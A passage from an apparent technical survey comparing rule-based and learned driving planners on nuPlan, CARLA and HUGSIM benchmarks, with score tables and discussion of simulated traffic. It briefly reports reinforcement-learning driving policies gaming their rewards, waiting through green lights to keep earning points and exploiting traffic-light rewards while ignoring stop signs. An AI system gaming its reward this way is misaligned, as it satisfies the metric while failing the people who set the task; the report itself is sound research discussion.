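| PDM-Open | learned by imitation | 86 | 50 | 54 |
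| IDM | hand-written | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | hand-written | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | both | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human drive | – | 100 | 94 | 80 |

Planners that imitate human drivers led in open loop, while rule-based planners led in closed loop. PDM-Open had the best open-loop score even though it receives only the centre line and the car's own recent motion, with no information about other road users. In closed loop, its small errors accumulate and can make the car veer off the road.

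PDM-Hybrid adds a learned correction to PDM-Closed's path, but only to the part more than two seconds ahead. The simulated car's controller never uses that part, so the correction improves the prediction without affecting the driving. When Dauner and colleagues applied the correction to the whole path, the score in reactive traffic dropped from 92 to 58. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams.

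### How much the test favoured the rules

PDM-Closed's lead is open to doubt for two reasons, and Dauner and colleagues acknowledge the facts behind both. The reactive traffic follows IDM, the same model PDM-Closed uses to generate its candidates. PDM-Closed's scoring also closely resembles the benchmark's, so it optimises almost exactly what the test measures.

The recorded human drives show that the IDM traffic is artificial. They score 94 when the other cars replay their real movements but only 80 when those cars follow IDM, 12 points below PDM-Closed. However, PDM-Closed also led the other planners in replayed traffic, so the traffic model cannot explain all of its advantage.

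*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM traffic with vehicles controlled by a diffusion model, a neural network that generates movements by gradually removing noise. Only the vehicles that interact most with the tested car react to it, and the rest repeat their recorded movements. Each pair of scores in the table lists IDM traffic first and learned traffic second. Test14-Hard is a set of difficult scenarios.

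| Planner | Origin | Test14-Random | Change | Test14-Hard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | hand-written | 72.42 → 70.75 | −1.67 | 62.26 → 57.49 | −4.77 |
| PDM-Closed | hand-written | 91.64 → 90.62 | −1.02 | 75.19 → 67.33 | −7.86 |
| PDM-Hybrid | both | 91.29 → 90.48 | −0.81 | 76.07 → 67.44 | −8.63 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 56.46 → 59.79 | +3.33 | 42.80 → 46.13 | +3.33 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 60.92 → 66.19 | +5.27 | 49.06 → 55.71 | +6.65 |
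| RasterModel | learned | 68.64 → 66.28 | −2.36 | 52.44 → 51.12 | −1.32 |
| PlanTF | learned | 78.86 → 84.98 | +6.12 | 60.34 → 73.41 | +13.07 |
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 83.21 → 88.46 | +5.25 | 68.83 → 75.70 | +6.87 |
| Recorded human drive | – | 75.86 → 94.25 | +18.39 | 68.80 → 85.85 | +17.05 |

Every rule-based planner lost points, and four of the five learned planners gained points, although Peng and colleagues write as if all five did. PDM-Closed kept first place on the random scenarios but fell behind both PlanTF and Diffusion Planner on the hard ones.

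The new traffic may instead favor planners trained to copy human drivers, because it stays closer to what the recorded cars did, as the much higher human scores suggest. The hard set also puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage, because its creators chose scenarios in which that planner did badly.

### Improved rules in 2026

PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, and it plans its route only once. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a rule-based successor, RAD, which replans its route at every step and also considers neighbouring lanes, including those for oncoming traffic. If something blocks the road, RAD reduces the penalty for driving on the wrong side so that it can get past. This is a hand-written exception to a norm, and human drivers make similar exceptions all the time.

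RAD scored 80.5 on Test14-Hard, compared with 75.2 for PDM-Closed. On InterPlan, which adds obstacles and extra vehicles to nuPlan scenes, RAD scored 72 and PDM-Closed scored 42. LAD, a learned planner by the same team that uses a language model, scored 70.8 on Test14-Hard and 40 on InterPlan. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many supposedly hard scenes require only better lane-changing, and that learning matters more where right of way is ambiguous. All these scores come from tests in IDM traffic, and RAD is only partly hand-written, since its candidates include typical manoeuvres extracted from recorded human driving.

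Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, tested 16 textbook planners, each pairing one of four ways to find a path with one of four ways to choose the motion along it. The best planner on nuPlan scored 90.0 on Val14 in replayed traffic and 79.3 on Test14-Hard in reactive traffic. It uses its own scoring rather than a near copy of the benchmark's, so copying the metric is not essential for a high score, but Look tuned its scoring weights against the official metric using a random search over 84 training scenarios.

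In a different experiment, Look tested planners without the accurate positions that nuPlan supplies. It used UniAD, an end-to-end model that learns every step from camera images to a planned path. Look kept UniAD's perception and forecasts, replaced only its planner, and ran the result in HUGSIM, a simulator that produces realistic images. Nine textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's learned planner and seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's planner.

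The improvement was largest with stationary and oncoming cars. UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, while the best textbook planner hit it in 13. There was no improvement with cars that deliberately steered at the tested vehicle, because the forecasts did not anticipate the swerve. HUGSIM ignores the direction of traffic, so a planner can use the oncoming lane without penalty. There are also stronger learned competitors than UniAD. WA-JEPA, a newer model, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, and others have reported scores of up to 54.7 on different versions of the test.

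### Learning to drive by trial and error

Unlike a planner trained by imitation, one trained by reinforcement learning has to deal with its own mistakes during training. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a planner with PPO, the method also used to train several of the microRTS networks. They first tried a popular reward that adds up points for the right speed, position and direction. With this reward, a car earns points continuously while it waits at a red light, and some policies learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red one. Jaeger and colleagues replaced it with a reward for completing the route. A collision ends the episode, and an offence such as speeding reduces the reward for as long as the offence lasts.

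The simpler reward allowed training on much more data. On a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, the driving score rose from 31 after 10 million samples to 64 after 300 million, which took a week on eight GPUs. PDM-Lite, a hand-written planner, scored 73 on the same routes, but it receives advance information about the type of hazard ahead and has special rules for some types. On nuPlan's Val14, CaRL scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic after 500 million samples. Both scores are 1.5 points below those that Look lists for PDM-Closed, so by 2025 a learned planner performed nearly as well as a rule-based one on this test.

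In self-play, the other drivers learn too. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained GIGAFLOW (2025) by having copies of one policy drive all the vehicles, with no human demonstrations. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues adopted GIGAFLOW's technique of giving the network its reward weights as an input, so that a single policy can learn many driving styles. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that GIGAFLOW used only synthetic maps and that all its vehicles handled the same way.

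Self-play policies cause fewer collisions when trained on a wider variety of maps. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports an at-fault collision rate in IDM traffic of 42.8% after training on ten maps, 5.8% after 1,000 and 3.2% after 10,000, with no further improvement at 50,000. Human data helped when maps were scarce. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving to the training cut the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%, while adding three hours cut it only to 21.8%.

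Policies that train only with copies of themselves can also miss human norms. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports results from a team that hopes to put a self-play policy on the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The policies nearly always turned from the correct lane and crossed junctions without collisions, but they ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic lights and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. They also scored lower than GIGAFLOW on the CARLA and Waymax benchmarks. *SPACeR* (2025) notes more generally that a policy that maximises its reward may behave in ways that people cannot predict or safely coordinate with. Copies can do well under any convention they share, as the simulated berry-planters did, but a car on a real road has to follow the existing one.

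Self-play can also help to train end-to-end models. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a network learns to copy a policy trained in the style of GIGAFLOW, in situations that arise while the network itself is driving. On HUGSIM, this scored 14.6 points higher than plain imitation. The same method with a single learning car scored only 3.1 points below the full method, so most of the benefit came from practising in closed loop.

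### Ordinary scenes and crowded ones

Distelzweig and colleagues tested PDM-Closed and a self-play policy on the same scenes, with several kinds of traffic. They used two sets of 1,000 scenes. One is a random sample, and the other contains the most interactive scenes they could find, with many vehicles nearby and several crossing the tested car's path. A planner gets points for a scene only if it reaches its goal, stays on the road and causes no collision.

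| Planner | Random scenes, IDM traffic | Interactive scenes, IDM traffic | Interactive scenes, self-play traffic | Interactive scenes, replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 63.7 | 24.0 | 29.1 | 20.6 |
| Self-play policy | 58.8 | 46.7 | 59.5 | 38.8 |
| Hybrid of the two | 65.8 | 48.5 | 59.4 | 41.7 |

In all eight kinds of traffic, PDM-Closed did better on the random scenes and the self-play policy did better on the interactive ones. Of the driving results, this comes closest to supporting the claim that hand-written rules fail as interactions multiply. But the selection of interactive scenes also favoured those that require a turn or a lane change. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, so its low scores reflect that limitation as well as heavier traffic. RAD's improvement on InterPlan suggests that better rules could recover some of the lost performance.

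Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to the drivers they trained with. The self-play policy scored 35% lower among replayed human traffic than among copies of itself. However, PDM-Closed, which has no training opponents, lost 29% between the same two conditions. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from replayed traffic being harder for planners in general, perhaps because the replayed cars never give way.

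The hybrid uses PDM-Closed unless all 15 candidates score zero. In that case, it simulates several of the self-play policy's top-ranked actions for one second and picks the best. The hybrid scored highest in 15 of the 16 combinations of scenes and traffic.

### What is learned in a robotaxi

Karnchanachari and colleagues, who have their own robotaxi, wrote in 2024 that machine learning had replaced hand-made methods for perceiving objects and predicting their movements, but that planning was slow to follow. One reason they give is that learned planners lack formal safety guarantees, which makes them hard to certify. Many planners themselves combine learned and hand-written parts. Dauner and colleagues cite the example of DriveIRL, a learned planner that has driven a real car and whose plans pass through a hand-written safety filter.

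A fleet's safety record measures the whole vehicle, including its sensors, maps, perception and any remote staff, so it cannot show whether a result comes from the rules or the training. Separating the causes is difficult even in simulation. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 of Look's HUGSIM runs. In 31 of them, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so those collisions can be attributed to UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and Look's results do not show whether planning or perception was at fault.

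Nobody can replay the same moment on a real road with a different planner. Operators also drive in different cities, weather and traffic, and they update their software often, so comparing two companies does not isolate the effect of their planning methods.

Even a fair trial would be slow because serious crashes are rare. Suppose two fleets differed only in their planners, and one had a serious crash every million kilometres while the other had 20% fewer. By a standard statistical calculation, each fleet would have to drive about 350 million kilometres for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and neither fleet's software could change during the trial. An operator can get an answer sooner by running both planners on recorded scenes, but the result then depends again on how the simulated traffic behaves.
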